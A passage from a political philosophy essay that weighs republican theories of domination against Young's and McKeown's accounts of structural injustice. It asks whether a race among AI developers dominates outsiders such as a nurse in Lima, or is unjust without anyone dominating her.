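Gädeke could agree, at least if the former slaves are alone on the island. She thinks a system has no power beyond the people in it, and nobody there is sustaining this one. She would disagree with Lovett if other free islanders had stayed and still treated the former slaves as inferiors and disregarded what they said. Gädeke would call that systemic domination, while Lovett would see only a danger that new owners might arrive.

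Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, answers Lovett with the example of a state that bars members of minority sects from its best universities. The rule is public and officials apply it impartially. The admissions officer has no discretion, so a rejected student is not at his mercy. Blunt calls the officer an "agent of domination", who supports the system, rather than a "dominating agent", who could decide the case as he pleased. The student still lives under a rule she had no power to contest.

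Blunt has a good case against Lovett, who thinks that impartial enforcement of known rules is enough to prevent domination. His case is weaker against Pettit, who thinks that the people subject to a power must control it. Someone made the rule about universities, and Blunt himself says that the dominators in such cases are the people who shape the system, so an agent-centred republican could name the legislature as the dominator.

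Gädeke's woman at the helpdesk is harder to explain away, since no legislature made the norms she lives under. She plainly has a complaint about those norms even once she has made sure that they will never put her in some man's power, so that risk cannot be the only reason they matter. A republican can admit this and call the problem inequality or disrespect instead of domination. Gädeke replies that domination is bad, as Pettit himself says, because it deprives people of their standing, and the norms have already deprived the woman of hers.

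The same test applies to AI. Suppose every leading developer closed tomorrow, but the investors, the chip factories and the rivalry between governments remained. On the agent-centred view, the nurse would be free of the developers' domination until somebody replaced them. Gädeke would call her dominated in the meantime only if the remaining norms denied her standing.

### Which norms deny outsiders standing?

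The conviction that losing the race is unacceptable is the obvious candidate for a norm that works as sexist norms do, but it is about rivals, whereas sexist norms are about women. Someone can hold it without thinking about the nurse or believing that she is worth less than anyone else.

A norm can still silence people through the way others use it. In the sexist society Gädeke describes, no one hears a woman's "no" as a refusal. Something similar would happen in the race if people heard every request to slow down as a favour to the enemy. However, an American who opposed the race would get the same response as the nurse, though the American could still vote. Used in this way, "we must win" would silence an opinion, while sexist norms disempower a group whatever its members think.

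The word "we" does more to exclude the nurse. People generally expect governments to answer to their own citizens, and few think that a foreigner may demand an explanation. If a government also believes that it must win, it can put foreigners in danger without treating their objections as reasons to stop. The nurse's nationality then determines whether her objections count. It does not matter that nationality is a less insulting reason for ignoring someone than sex. Gädeke thinks that even a liking for Star Wars could mark out a school bully's victims, as long as the other pupils and the staff went along with it.

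A sceptic could reply that this norm treats everyone alike, since Peru's government does not answer to Americans either. Gädeke's remarks about language suggest an answer. The rules of a language constrain everyone but don't usually disempower anyone, because every speaker has a part in changing them. Peruvians, by contrast, have little part in deciding how governments handle AI. Even if the norm is formally reciprocal, the US government's decisions can expose Peruvians to a danger from AI that Peru's government has no comparable power to impose on Americans.

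Outsiders may be able to argue that they are dominated without identifying a demeaning norm. Gädeke also thinks that domination would be endemic in a state of nature, because the lack of effective institutions systematically empowers the strong. If no international body can check a leading developer, outsiders are in a somewhat similar condition. This is probably their best argument on her theory, but it would apply equally to nuclear weapons. The AI race would then be one example of a domination found throughout international politics.

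Gädeke also warns that real places that look lawless usually have a more stable pattern underneath. She distinguishes a poor neighbourhood that a working state's police neglect from a country in civil war. It therefore matters why nobody checks the developers. International institutions may just be slow to build. But if governments are blocking them for fear of falling behind, the belief that "we must win" helps to keep outsiders powerless, even though it isn't about them.

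## The view that institutions or competition itself dominate

Gädeke denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people who act within it. Other philosophers hold that an institution or a market can itself dominate people. If they are right, the AI race could dominate the nurse in Lima even though none of the competitors controls the race.

### Slavery as the master

Hasan argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave, as labour law dominates the worker, and that individuals as such never dominate anyone. A slave who is sold gets a new master but is no freer, and if he runs away, strangers may catch him and bring him back. His owners may change while slavery remains, so slavery itself can seem to be his master. On this view, the slave-owner presumably matters only because he holds a position that slavery created.

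Pettit and Lovett hold that only people dominate and that institutions just help them do it, a position Hasan calls "the facilitation view". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that it makes a slave-owner essentially the same as a robber in a back alley. The slave-owner relies on law and custom and the robber on a gun, but both can interfere with their victims as they please. Hasan also points to people who have no master but cannot escape conditions in which someone might enslave them at any time. They already seem unfree, though no particular person has power over them yet.

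Pettit can explain what is different about the robber, since he thinks that power dominates less when it depends on a lucky opportunity. The robber's power ends when his victim gets out of the alley, while a slave-owner's lasts for years. Hasan's own view has an awkward consequence too, because it implies that a slave has a complaint only against the law that gives the owner his power. Surely the slave also has a complaint against the owner.

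The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a modern workplace where workers seem to be dominated without a dominator. In some warehouses, software assigns the work and penalises slow workers by cutting their hours or dismissing them, and the workers usually have no way to contest its decisions. Republican theorists normally reply that people dominate others through such systems. In this case, the company that runs the warehouse chose the software and can switch it off. This reply works less well for the AI race, because no single developer can end the race.

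It is not obvious, though, which institution would be the nurse's master. Slavery gave the slave a legal status and set rules for how others could treat him, whereas the rivalry between AI companies gives the nurse no status. The laws that allow a company in California to build a dangerous system, and give a Peruvian no right to object, are closer to what Hasan has in mind. But those laws would be the same if only one company were building AI, so if his argument applies to the nurse, it is mainly about the law.

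### Everyone in the market

In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as a republican who discovered a new form of domination, in which the competitive market rules everyone who depends on it. Kandiyali explains in *Should socialists be republicans?* (2022) that Roberts calls this domination impersonal because nobody can identify the people responsible. They are "unknown buyers and sellers", whose separate decisions add up to a market force.

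Suppose a shoemaker's customers start buying cheaper shoes from a factory. They mean him no harm, and he has never met most of them. He must cut his prices, make something else or close his shop, and he cannot ask the customers to justify their decision. He can respond by making better or cheaper shoes, but that puts more pressure on other shoemakers. In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, Cordelli (2025) quotes Roberts's conclusion that the market turns every producer into "a slave to the decisions of others", who need not consult him.

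Factory owners, like their workers, depend on the market. Roberts told Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination* that capitalists "must act as they do or be replaced by other, more effective capitalists". Roberts therefore denies that this is a case of one class dominating another. Gourevitch, by contrast, considers the capitalists the workers' masters.

Other readers of Marx pay more attention to property ownership. Spectre's *Marx's Republican Communism* quotes Bruno Leipold's view that Marx studied how arbitrary power worked through "a structure of property ownership and impersonal market forces". Someone who includes property in the structure has more reason to treat owners and workers differently, even if both are subject to market forces.

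*Slavery with extra steps* compares a person in a market with a slave. It concludes that both suffer the same specific harm, which it calls the "logic of domination", but that different kinds of relation cause it. A master can pick out one slave, give him orders and set him free, while none of a shoemaker's customers can do any of this to him. The shoemaker is also a customer, and puts the same kind of pressure on the people who sell him bread.

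The paper bridges this gap with Pettit's idea of discursive control, which a person has, roughly, if others deal with her by giving her reasons and listening to hers. A slave lacks it because his master does not have to listen, and the shoemaker could be said to lack it because no one is there to listen when market changes hurt him.

But lacking a hearing can't be the whole of domination. A castaway has nobody to reason with either, yet he isn't dominated. The shoemaker differs from him because other people's decisions are changing his life, and he might reasonably expect a say in some of them. Extending Pettit's account to markets requires explaining which ones, since few people think they owe a shoemaker an explanation for buying their shoes elsewhere.

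### If competition dominates the racers too

Roberts was writing about nineteenth-century capitalism, but his argument extends fairly easily to AI. A company that slows down expects a rival to overtake it and win its customers. If it thinks its rivals are reckless, it may try to beat them, which gives those rivals another reason to hurry. The AI company employees who signed the 2026 letter complained of much the same pressure. On Roberts's view, both they and the people who run the companies would be right to feel dominated.

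The leading AI companies know one another and react to one another's decisions, so the race between them is less impersonal than a market for shoes, where a shoemaker doesn't know most of his customers and no single customer matters much to him. Roberts's argument fits better where these companies depend on the wider market, for instance when they need money from investors who could put it elsewhere.

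His view also implies that some wealthy people are dominated, which many people on the left dislike. Cordelli discusses a version of republicanism on which people are dominated if they depend on others' cooperation and cannot make those others take account of their interests. She points out that a New York rentier, who lives on income from property, depends in this way on investors and global markets. The rentier would then be dominated even if she is unlikely to lose her income, just as republicans hold that a slave is dominated even if the owner is kind. Most radical republicans reject this conclusion, though Roberts accepts it. If the argument applied to AI, both the nurse and the billionaire owner of a leading developer would be dominated.

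Someone can be dominated and still dominate others. Some Roman slaves had slaves of their own, known as *vicarii*, who were no freer for having a master who was also a slave. An executive could argue that she is a victim too by quoting Roberts, who says that commercial society makes people "systematically irresponsible" for their economic life. But pressure from rivals would not show that a developer has no power over the nurse.

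The pressure also does not excuse everything a developer does. A company that wants to slow down and fears only falling behind should welcome a rule that slows it and its rivals equally. If it lobbies against such a rule, it helps maintain the pressure it complains about. The people who profit from the race can therefore be to blame for prolonging it, even if none of them could safely leave it on their own.

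### The weather objection

Many philosophers think that markets, like hurricanes, cannot dominate people. Cordelli sets out the problem by considering three possible definitions of domination. If domination means subjection to a will, markets cannot dominate, because they have no will. If it means subjection to any uncontrolled power, hurricanes dominate too. Adding Gädeke's requirement that the power be tied to differences in status excludes hurricanes, but then the price mechanism does not seem to dominate either, since everyone is subject to it and it places nobody above anyone else.

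Kandiyali objects that the unknown buyers and sellers are too scattered to have a unified will. He also thinks that markets limit arbitrary power, because an employer who keeps hiring and firing people on a whim is likely to go out of business. He accepts that employers still have plenty of arbitrary power, but denies that the market is its source. Competition may limit the power of AI developers in a similar way. A single developer with no rivals could set its own pace, and outsiders would depend on its decisions even more than they do now.

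Roberts agrees with his critics that domination involves subjection to a will. Kandiyali notes that Roberts criticises theories that separate the two, because they make domination "nothing more than a metaphor". For Roberts, market forces are the combined preferences of buyers and producers, so people are still dominating people. Roberts and his critics disagree about whether many wills add up to a power that can dominate when no one has willed the result. Cordelli thinks that, even if they do, Roberts cannot call the result unjust, because on his own account nobody is responsible for it, just as nobody is responsible for a hurricane.

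Unlike the wind, competition has rules that people can change. Cordelli answers that if a state could prevent hurricanes but did nothing, the state might dominate its citizens, but the hurricanes still would not. Likewise, if governments could restrain a market and fail to do so, the complaint should be about the governments.

This is a good answer where a government stands outside the competition and can control it. Cordelli doubts that any single state can control capitalism, and says that capitalism's pressures arguably dominate states too. In the AI race, the governments with the most influence are competing with each other. The nurse can still complain that they have failed to agree on limits. But her complaint would be against several governments that could stop the danger only by acting together, and it is not clear that any one of them is her master.

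Kandiyali thinks that socialists should base their complaint about markets on a different idea of freedom, self-determination, which requires more than the absence of a master. He imagines a society that decides what to produce by lottery. A lottery has no will, so it does not dominate anyone, but people would still not be running their own economic lives. The nurse could make a similar complaint. If a lottery determined how fast companies developed AI, she would have no more say over her future than she has now.

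### Are the bosses free enough to be masters?

*Up Close and Personal* defends the ordinary view that a worker's boss dominates her. Gourevitch thinks this view picks out too few dominators, and the paper replies that the other owners only help cause her domination. The opposite objection is that it picks out too many, because bosses have no real choice about how to treat their workers.

The political theorist Michael Thompson makes this second objection with the example of a factory owner who could sack his workers and move production abroad, where labour is cheaper. Thompson thinks the economy would force the owner to move production whatever sort of person he was, so the workers depend less on him than on the system. Marx had written that free competition subjects every capitalist to "external coercive laws".

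*Up Close and Personal* gives two replies. First, even if the market dictated every business decision, the owner could still harass his workers or interfere in their politics, because neither need affect his profits. Second, the market does not dictate every business decision. This reply draws on the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's view that a choice is voluntary when the chooser has more than one acceptable option. An option is unacceptable if it would push the chooser's well-being below a certain threshold. A traveller who must give a highwayman his money or die has only one acceptable option, and so does a worker who must take a job or starve. A factory owner who stays put and makes less money is in a much better position than either of them.

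The paper agrees with Thompson that the market is usually a good guide to what owners will do. Most will follow the profits, so appealing to their consciences is a waste of time, and reformers should instead change the laws and incentives that give owners their power. The paper disagrees only with the idea that owners have no choice because their choices are predictable.

The reply about harassment applies to AI only to a limited extent. A developer under intense pressure could still decide freely how its chatbot answers questions about politics, and this might give it some power over the nurse. But her main worry is that it will build something dangerous, and its rivals are said to force that decision on it.

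Olsaretti's test is more useful, though it is hard to apply to a company. A company has no well-being of its own, and it is unclear whether bankruptcy should count as unacceptable for it when all its employees could find other work. If only the executives' well-being counts, very little of what AI companies do is involuntary, because an executive who lost her job for slowing AI development would probably still have a comfortable life. A state that fears conquest by a rival with better AI has a stronger excuse, if the fear is justified.

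### Cordelli's criticisms and a reply

Cordelli's article criticizes radical republicans, who think that capitalism is unjust because owners dominate workers. She argues, among other things, that owning a factory does not give someone power over workers in the way that owning a slave gives someone power over the slave. The factory is useless as capital unless investors expect it to make a profit. Lyft, a ride-sharing company, was worth $15 billion in 2019, although it was losing money and did not own its cars. In the early 1980s, by contrast, high interest rates closed many American factories whose machines worked as well as ever. No owner controls what investors expect, so no owner has power over workers simply by being an owner.

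A reply in the same journal argues that someone can control a thing without controlling what makes it valuable. A man who owns all the wells can make people work for him on extortionate terms, though he doesn't control how much they value water. A mafioso may be powerful only because everyone believes he is, and he need not control that belief either. This seems right, and it matters for AI. A leading developer may depend on investors' hopes and could lose its power if they lost faith in it, but it has that power in the meantime.

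Cordelli also denies that employers' control over jobs is a power of interference. An employer who offers a poor person a badly paid job may exploit her, but he gives her another option and takes none away. The reply concedes that domination need not involve interference. It argues that capitalism makes the poor into servants of the rich, and that free and equal people could not agree to this. The nurse's case does not depend on settling this dispute, because although a racer that offers her a chatbot adds to her options, a disaster caused by its research would remove them.

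Cordelli's remaining criticism bears most directly on whether a race can dominate. If radical republicans look for particular dominators, they struggle to find anyone who intends the result. A pensioner whose savings are invested in a factory, for example, does not intend to dominate its workers. If radical republicans instead say that capitalism dominates impersonally, they face the weather objection.

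The reply agrees with her that impersonal domination is a hopeless idea, and proposes a way to do without it. In its example, two sunbathers see a child drowning. They can save her only if one swims north and the other south, and anyone who goes alone will break a hand and fail. The child is not white, and each sunbather reasonably but wrongly believes that the other is a racist who will not help. Neither has a duty to swim alone, but together they ought to save her. Capitalists as a group could likewise wrong workers, even if no single capitalist wrongs anyone.

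If that is right, the racers might have a duty to slow down together even if none of them has a duty to slow down alone. They could not then treat the race like a hurricane, for which no one is responsible. But the sunbathers do not dominate the child. They fail to rescue her from a danger they did not create, and she would have had the same complaint if they had been lazy. The example shows how a group can be responsible for something that no member could prevent, but it does not explain why a group that fails in its duty should count as dominating anyone.

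Cordelli herself thinks that capitalism alienates people from their society, because investment markets decide its future and citizens cannot see that future as their own doing. She compares this to a reliable computer making a person's most important decisions, such as whether to have children. Even if every decision were good, the person's life would not feel like her own. The reply is that a people cannot hand itself over to such a machine, just as a person cannot sell herself into slavery, so a theory of domination can condemn the machine too. The nurse could well feel alienated if AI companies remade the world around her, but so could an American, since Cordelli thinks capitalism alienates all citizens.

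### What each side must show

Suppose every AI system is harmless and the race ends without hurting anyone. If the race was only dangerous, the nurse was lucky, like someone who lives beside a volcano that never erupts. If it dominated her, something was wrong the whole time even though she came to no harm, as with the slave of a kindly master.

Those who think that competition dominates must explain what the domination consists of. They can point to the fact that people in the AI race make decisions about a person's safety without having to justify them to her. But shoppers also make decisions that affect a shoemaker without having to justify them to him. Anyone who thinks that the race dominates and the shoe market does not has to find a difference between them. That difference can't be the size of the danger, since a volcano can be just as dangerous without dominating anyone. Roberts avoids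 this problem by accepting that both dominate, which makes domination very common.

Critics of the view have to explain why it should matter so much to the nurse whether a single agent directs the race. She has no more say over several companies than over one, as in the case of the ten companies that merged. The critics can say that each company dominates her separately, but then they must show that each has enough power and freedom of choice to do so.

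## The view that the race is unjust but not dominating

The nurse in Lima could complain that the race is unjust whether or not anything dominates her. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of injustice without a culprit. She was writing about housing and the clothing trade, so what follows about AI is an inference from her account.

### Sandy looks for a flat

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer has bought her building and plans to turn it into condominiums. At first she doesn't mind, because the building is falling apart and she spends more than three hours a day commuting. But flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so she can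 live further out. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, but she must deposit three months' rent, which she no longer has. She may soon be homeless.

Nobody has treated Sandy badly. The agent made a special effort to help her search, the landlord who sold the building did nothing unusual, and large deposits are normal. Yet Young denies that Sandy has merely had bad luck, like someone struck by lightning. A city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing will predictably have too few cheap flats. Professionals who want to live in the centre give investors a reason to convert old buildings. People who think the suburbs are safer move there with their money, which makes parts of the city less safe. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs too, so she plays a small part in the process that harms her.

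On Young's definition, a structural injustice threatens large categories of people with domination *or* with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while the same process benefits others. So someone who doubts that the AI race dominates outsiders can still call it unjust, because the threat of deprivation is enough. The nurse could lose much more in an AI disaster than Sandy would by losing her flat. The nurse can also complain before any disaster happens, because Sandy suffers an injustice even while she still has a home.

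It may seem puzzling that an injustice can exist when nobody has acted unjustly. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, begins with a 1971 newspaper report that Catholic bishops were moving towards a broader idea of sin, which would include "structural" injustice. Young's answer is that Sandy's difficulties have social causes. People who think that markets dominate give much the same answer when critics compare markets to hurricanes. The answer works better for injustice, because a law or a distribution of housing can be unjust without having a will, whereas many philosophers think that only something with a will can dominate.

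### Responsibility without blame

Young calls the way courts assign responsibility the liability model. Under this model, a person is responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing, and finding one person guilty usually clears the other suspects. She thinks this model is right for thugs who beat up garment workers and for the factory managers who hire them. But punishing the thugs doesn't change the clothing trade, and when one sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else.

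Young therefore adds a social connection model, on which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. They are responsible for what happens next, even though most of them are not to blame. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together, because one shopper who boycotts sweatshops will not improve conditions in them. The shopper might instead persuade other people, join a campaign or press her government to act. Young leaves people considerable discretion about how to help.

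Young thinks people owe justice to those with whom they are socially connected, not just to their fellow citizens and not equally to every human being. AI companies have customers, workers and suppliers in many countries, and if the nurse uses a chatbot she is connected to at least one of these companies. A Peruvian farmer who has never been online may have no such dealings with any racer. Young's account can probably include him, because she also counts practices through which people affect the conditions in which others act. But his connection with the racers would then be little more than the danger they put him in.

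One objection is that this model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. In her lecture, Young replies that people can set priorities by considering their connection to an injustice, their power over it, the privileges they gain from it and their interest in ending it. She later replaced connection, which everyone responsible has to some degree, with collective ability, the advantage of already belonging to an organisation that can act.

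These four grounds would give different people different reasons to do something about the AI race. Leading developers, their main suppliers and the American and Chinese governments have the most *power* to change it. Investors who have grown rich from it are *privileged* and could accept slower progress without serious hardship. The nurse has little power, but she has a strong *interest* in her own safety. If she belongs to a nurses' union, its *collective ability* would help her press Peru's government to speak up.

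Young expects victims to share the work of reform, partly because they often understand the problem best. Garment workers know what goes on in their factories, and factory monitoring schemes often fail when they leave the workers out. The nurse has no such inside knowledge of AI. Most people with that knowledge work for the AI companies, so in the race, the people with an interest in reform tend to lack the knowledge they need to pursue it.

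Some writers tie responsibility more closely to power. Marin (2024), in *Structural Responsibility*, holds that agents are responsible for unjust structures because their positions in those structures let them transform them. A leading developer can offer to slow down if its rivals do the same, but the nurse can make no comparable offer. Critics of Young worry that sharing responsibility so widely lets the powerful avoid answering to anyone in particular.

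### What Young meant by domination

Young herself thought that structural injustice was connected to domination. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter of her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, she says that injustice consists mainly of oppression and domination, and that it concerns decision-making procedures and culture as well as who gets what. She used "domination" to mean institutional conditions that keep people from helping to decide what they do or the conditions in which they do it.

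For Pettit, by contrast, domination requires another agent, "individual or collective", with an uncontrolled power to interfere. The two definitions can classify the same case differently. If an American regulator protected the nurse perfectly from every AI developer, some republicans would say that the developers no longer dominated her. She would still be dominated in Young's sense, because she would have no part in deciding how the regulator did its job.

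The race is a much easier case under Young's definition. The nurse only has to show that other people are making decisions that could transform her life and that no institution gives her a part in them. She doesn't have to show that any developer has decisive power over her, knows it has that power, or could slow down if it wished.

But the definition would also cover the American central bank, whose interest rates can affect jobs and prices in Peru. The nurse has no vote on those rates either. Young (1979) argued in *Self-Determination As Principle of Justice* for equal participation in decisions that govern people's actions within institutions of social cooperation. That narrower principle might leave out both the central bank and the AI race, because the nurse and the racers are not cooperating in any obvious way.

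Young also applied the idea of domination to whole peoples. *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005), her article on Palestine and Israel, contrasts self-determination in this sense with mere freedom from interference. On her view, self-determining peoples have relationships that they need to regulate jointly. By that standard, other governments must do more than leave Peru alone to respect its self-determination. If their AI projects endanger Peruvians, Peru has a claim to help make the rules. This demand is more manageable than giving every person a vote on every decision that affects her.

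Someone who calls the race unjust but not dominating can agree with Young about all of this. They disagree only with people who say the race dominates in Pettit's sense, the sense that matters for deciding whether the nurse has a master.

### A theory for millions and a race among a few

Sandy's story involves renters, lenders, estate agents, planners and many others. Nobody can show that one couple's decision to buy a condominium caused her landlord to sell. In the 2024 collection *What Is Structural Injustice?*, Jude Browne suggests that this untraceability could be the defining feature of structural injustice.

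Harm from the AI race can be traced to particular agents only in part. If one company's system caused a disaster, investigators could probably trace the system to the company and the decision to release it to particular executives. Tracing the pressure that made the company hurry would be much harder, because many rivals, investors and customers contributed to it. Young's model of structural injustice therefore fits the people around the competing companies better than it fits the companies themselves.

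The clothing trade also differs from the AI race in who is under pressure. Young describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney buys clothes from an importer, which buys from a Philippine exporter, which hires a contractor, which hires the factories. The retailer has more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Small subcontractors are often barely solvent, while the big retailers usually make large profits. The factory owners who say they have no choice are therefore among the weaker parties, whereas in the AI race it is the leaders who say this.

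Young can allow for some of this, because she keeps the liability model for specific wrongs and thinks greater power brings greater responsibility. A company that broke its own country's safety laws would be to blame, whatever its customers had done. But most of what worries outsiders may be legal. Young also says that executives of multinational retailers "rightly become indignant" when activists blame them for conditions in the factories. It is hard to extend the same sympathy to an AI executive who understands the danger, has a large say in what the company builds, and decides to go ahead.

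### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, thinks Young paid too little attention to power, even in Sandy's case. Structures give some actions worse consequences than others, but don't force people to act in a particular way. A tenant who campaigns for lower rents may get a bad reference and be unable to find another flat, whereas a landlord who charges less merely makes less money. Powerful agents have what McKeown calls more "elbow room", and she thinks they can therefore bear a kind of moral responsibility that most participants do not.

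She distinguishes three types of structural injustice. In the pure type, nobody intends or could foresee the injustice, and no agent can remedy it. In the avoidable type, the injustice is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but don't. In the deliberate type, powerful agents keep the injustice going because they benefit from it.

McKeown classifies Sandy's predicament as avoidable. She draws on the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee, which reports that 90 per cent of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers and 90 per cent of tenants do not. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Governments know about measures like this and could pay for them, so McKeown thinks the obstacle is a lack of political will.

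McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which Young had treated as a case where many participants share responsibility and most are not to blame. McKeown argues that multinational clothing companies lobby and write weak industry standards to keep labour cheap. She doubts that any structural injustice is pure. She thinks climate change comes closest because solving it may require a different economic system, but even there states and companies could do far more than they have.

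The AI race is not a pure structural injustice on this definition, because people inside it have foreseen the danger and written about it publicly. It is an avoidable structural injustice if somebody has the capacity to remedy it. One government could pay for Sandy's lawyer, but no single government or company can end the race. The American and Chinese governments could probably slow it a great deal if they acted together. McKeown's definition requires only "agents with the capacity to remedy the injustice", and leaves open whether the capacity counts if they have it only jointly.

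The race fits the deliberate type less well. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, asks whether injustice consists in making people vulnerable or in taking advantage of their vulnerability. On McKeown's account, clothing companies take advantage of it, since they could not pay workers so little if the workers had better choices. An AI company gains nothing from the danger to the nurse, and would make just as much money, probably more, if its systems were harmless.

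Bufacchi also objects that the deliberate type may not be structural at all. Structural injustice was distinctive because no one in particular was responsible for it, and bringing back intentions risks turning it into ordinary wrongdoing by particular people. McKeown could reply that the clothing companies could not succeed without laws, police forces and customers that support them. But if Bufacchi is right, the more power and choice the leading AI developers have, the less there is for a theory of structural injustice to explain, and an agent-centred republican theory could explain the rest.

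### Does "domination" add anything to "injustice"?

There is a good case for calling the race unjust without calling it dominating. If the race is unjust, that is already a serious reason to change it. The charge of injustice would hold even if every company showed that it could not slow down, while an agent-centred charge of domination might not. It also covers dangers that many companies create together, even if each adds little. And it doesn't require counting a market as a master, which risks making the concept of a master too broad.

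Young would add a practical reason, which is that people who are blamed tend to look for excuses or for someone else to accuse. The AI employees who have asked for help in slowing the race may be more useful to the nurse as allies than as targets of blame, and they might not join a campaign that described them as her masters.

A different ending to Sandy's story illustrates the case against dropping the charge of domination. Suppose a rich man lets her live rent-free in a pleasant flat near the mall for as long as he likes. She now has better housing than she could have afforded, but she will think twice before criticising him, dating someone he dislikes or complaining about the boiler. A housing subsidy to which she had a legal right would give her somewhere to live without making her depend on his goodwill.

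Young could say that the injustice remains because Sandy might still lose her home. That is true if the rich man is fickle. But if he is so reliable that her home is safer than most people's, it is much harder to say that she faces a threat of deprivation. A republican would still object, because her security depends on his will.

The danger to the nurse might similarly be removed without giving her any control. Compensation would not be enough, because a fund could replace her wages if AI took her job but could not make up for a disaster that killed her. Making AI safe is more promising. If engineers found a way to make AI systems harmless, and no company could undo it, she would no longer have a complaint about the danger. The racers would also lose their power to endanger her, so a republican would have no more reason than Young to object.

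If safety depended on the racers continuing to choose it, they would be in the kindly master's position. Each safe year would then weaken the complaint about the size of the danger, but not the complaint about who controls it. The nurse would therefore still have reason to ask for an outside check on developers with perfect safety records, which would be hard to justify by the size of the risk alone.

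Defenders of the injustice view can answer that they also object to the lack of control. Young's 1990 account of injustice includes lack of control. In *Two Kinds of Structural Injustice*, Kim separates unfreedom from inequality and treats both as forms of structural injustice. Claassen and Herzog (2021), in *Why economic agency matters*, try to overcome the division between theorists of justice and theorists of power. They argue that people suffer economic domination when they lose the economic agency they need to lead an autonomous life. Their example is the relation between creditors and debtors.

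This answer works, but it gives up most of what made the view distinctive. If the race is unjust partly because outsiders have no control over those who endanger them, then the answer reintroduces the charge of domination as part of the charge of injustice. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone in particular holds the power that outsiders fail to control. If some company or state does, the nurse has a complaint against it that is left out when the race is called unjust without mentioning domination. Otherwise, she loses little by calling the race only unjust.

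McKeown thinks the two ideas are compatible even in Sandy's case, where she holds that landlords dominate tenants with the support of the courts and the police. She takes her definition from Thomas Wartenberg, who thinks a dominator repeatedly and systematically uses its power to the detriment of the people subject to it, and keeps doing so because it benefits from them. The definition fits landlords, who live on their tenants' rent, but not the nurse's relation to the racers. The racers could carry on without her, and an agent that never uses its power would not count as a dominator. Bufacchi thinks McKeown moves too quickly from power to domination, since power is only an ability and may be harmless.

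The idea of domination also changes what counts as deliberate. No sane developer wants the nurse to be in danger, so the danger is at most a side effect it foresees and accepts. But a developer may well want to deny outsiders a veto over its plans, and may lobby to keep it that way. It would then be keeping the nurse powerless on purpose, even while sincerely hoping she comes to no harm.

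## When agents who are not organised hold power together

A group of people can often do things that no member could do alone. Agent-centred republicans hold that whether the group can dominate anyone depends on what connects its members. Lovett and Pettit distinguish multitudes, teams and group agents.

Shoppers whose separate purchases move a price are a *multitude*, since none of them needs to be thinking about the price. People who boycott a shop are a *team*. They coordinate for that one purpose but have no way of deciding together about anything else. A company is a *group agent*, because its decision-making procedures let it deal with problems its founders never foresaw.

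Pettit distinguishes teams from group agents by how they plan. A local council, which is a group agent, makes new plans as new dangers arise, while the lifesavers it hires are a team with a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. He used to say that only a group agent had a will, but he sets that restriction aside in his 2026 draft. The lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

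Teams can therefore dominate, but multitudes cannot, and the racers look more like a multitude.

### The coalition that could always form

Where republicans draw the line between a team and a multitude matters a great deal because of the coalition problem. Dowding's *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* describes this as the worry that some set of people could always combine against anyone. Simpson (2017) turned it into a dilemma in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*.

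Republican theorists want the state to protect people from one another, and they want the people to keep the state in check by voting, protesting and, in the last resort, revolting. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, and the people are not a group agent, because they have no way to reconcile their conflicting opinions. They have power over the state only because they could combine. But if that is enough to give them power over the state, it also gives them power over any one citizen. The people therefore dominate everyone if they can control the state, and the state dominates everyone if they cannot.

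Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, but none could alone. In one version, one master is ready to interfere and the other two are too kind to join in. In another, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is dominated in both versions, because only his masters' goodwill protects him and he would be wise to stay on good terms with all three.

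Simpson's more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the Indian group once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose the villagers now all reject the caste system. They could still overpower the Dalit together, and only their moral convictions stop them.

Simpson proposes a test for when people hold a power together. A group has the power to interfere with someone if it would succeed supposing all its members wanted to interfere by coordinating and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. By this test, the customers in a café have the power to throw out anyone who walks in, and even kings and generals are dominated. Simpson concludes that people can be free only if freedom may depend partly on the virtue of others, which Pettit's theory does not allow.

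### What turns neighbours into a team

Lovett and Pettit reply that wanting to coordinate is not enough. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live along her route could attack her successfully, though none could do it alone. Even if two of them would like to, they can't attack her together unless each knows that the other is willing and there is some obvious time and place to meet. Finding out who is willing is risky, because a man who suggests an attack to the wrong neighbour will be isolated.

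The two neighbours are therefore only a potential team. Lovett and Pettit call a team *capable* if its members would know when they shared a wish to interfere and would know how to act on it. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all knew that if one of them told a black customer to get out, the rest would back him up, so they dominated the black customer even if none of them said anything.

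This also answers the dilemma about the people and the state. Citizens who expect one another to join a protest against a coup are a capable team against the government, but that does not make them a capable team against a neighbour picked at random. The norms that help them resist a coup would probably make it harder to recruit them against such a neighbour.

Dowding calls the distinction between actual and potential coalitions Pettit's "simple solution". He objects that it makes domination depend on people's dispositions and on what they expect of others, so institutions alone cannot determine who is dominated. That is true, but it seems right in the café case. Repealing a segregation law would not free the black customer if the white customers still expected one another's support. Republicans can also explain why these expectations matter when a master's kindness does not, since the expectations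 determine whether an attempt to throw someone out would succeed.

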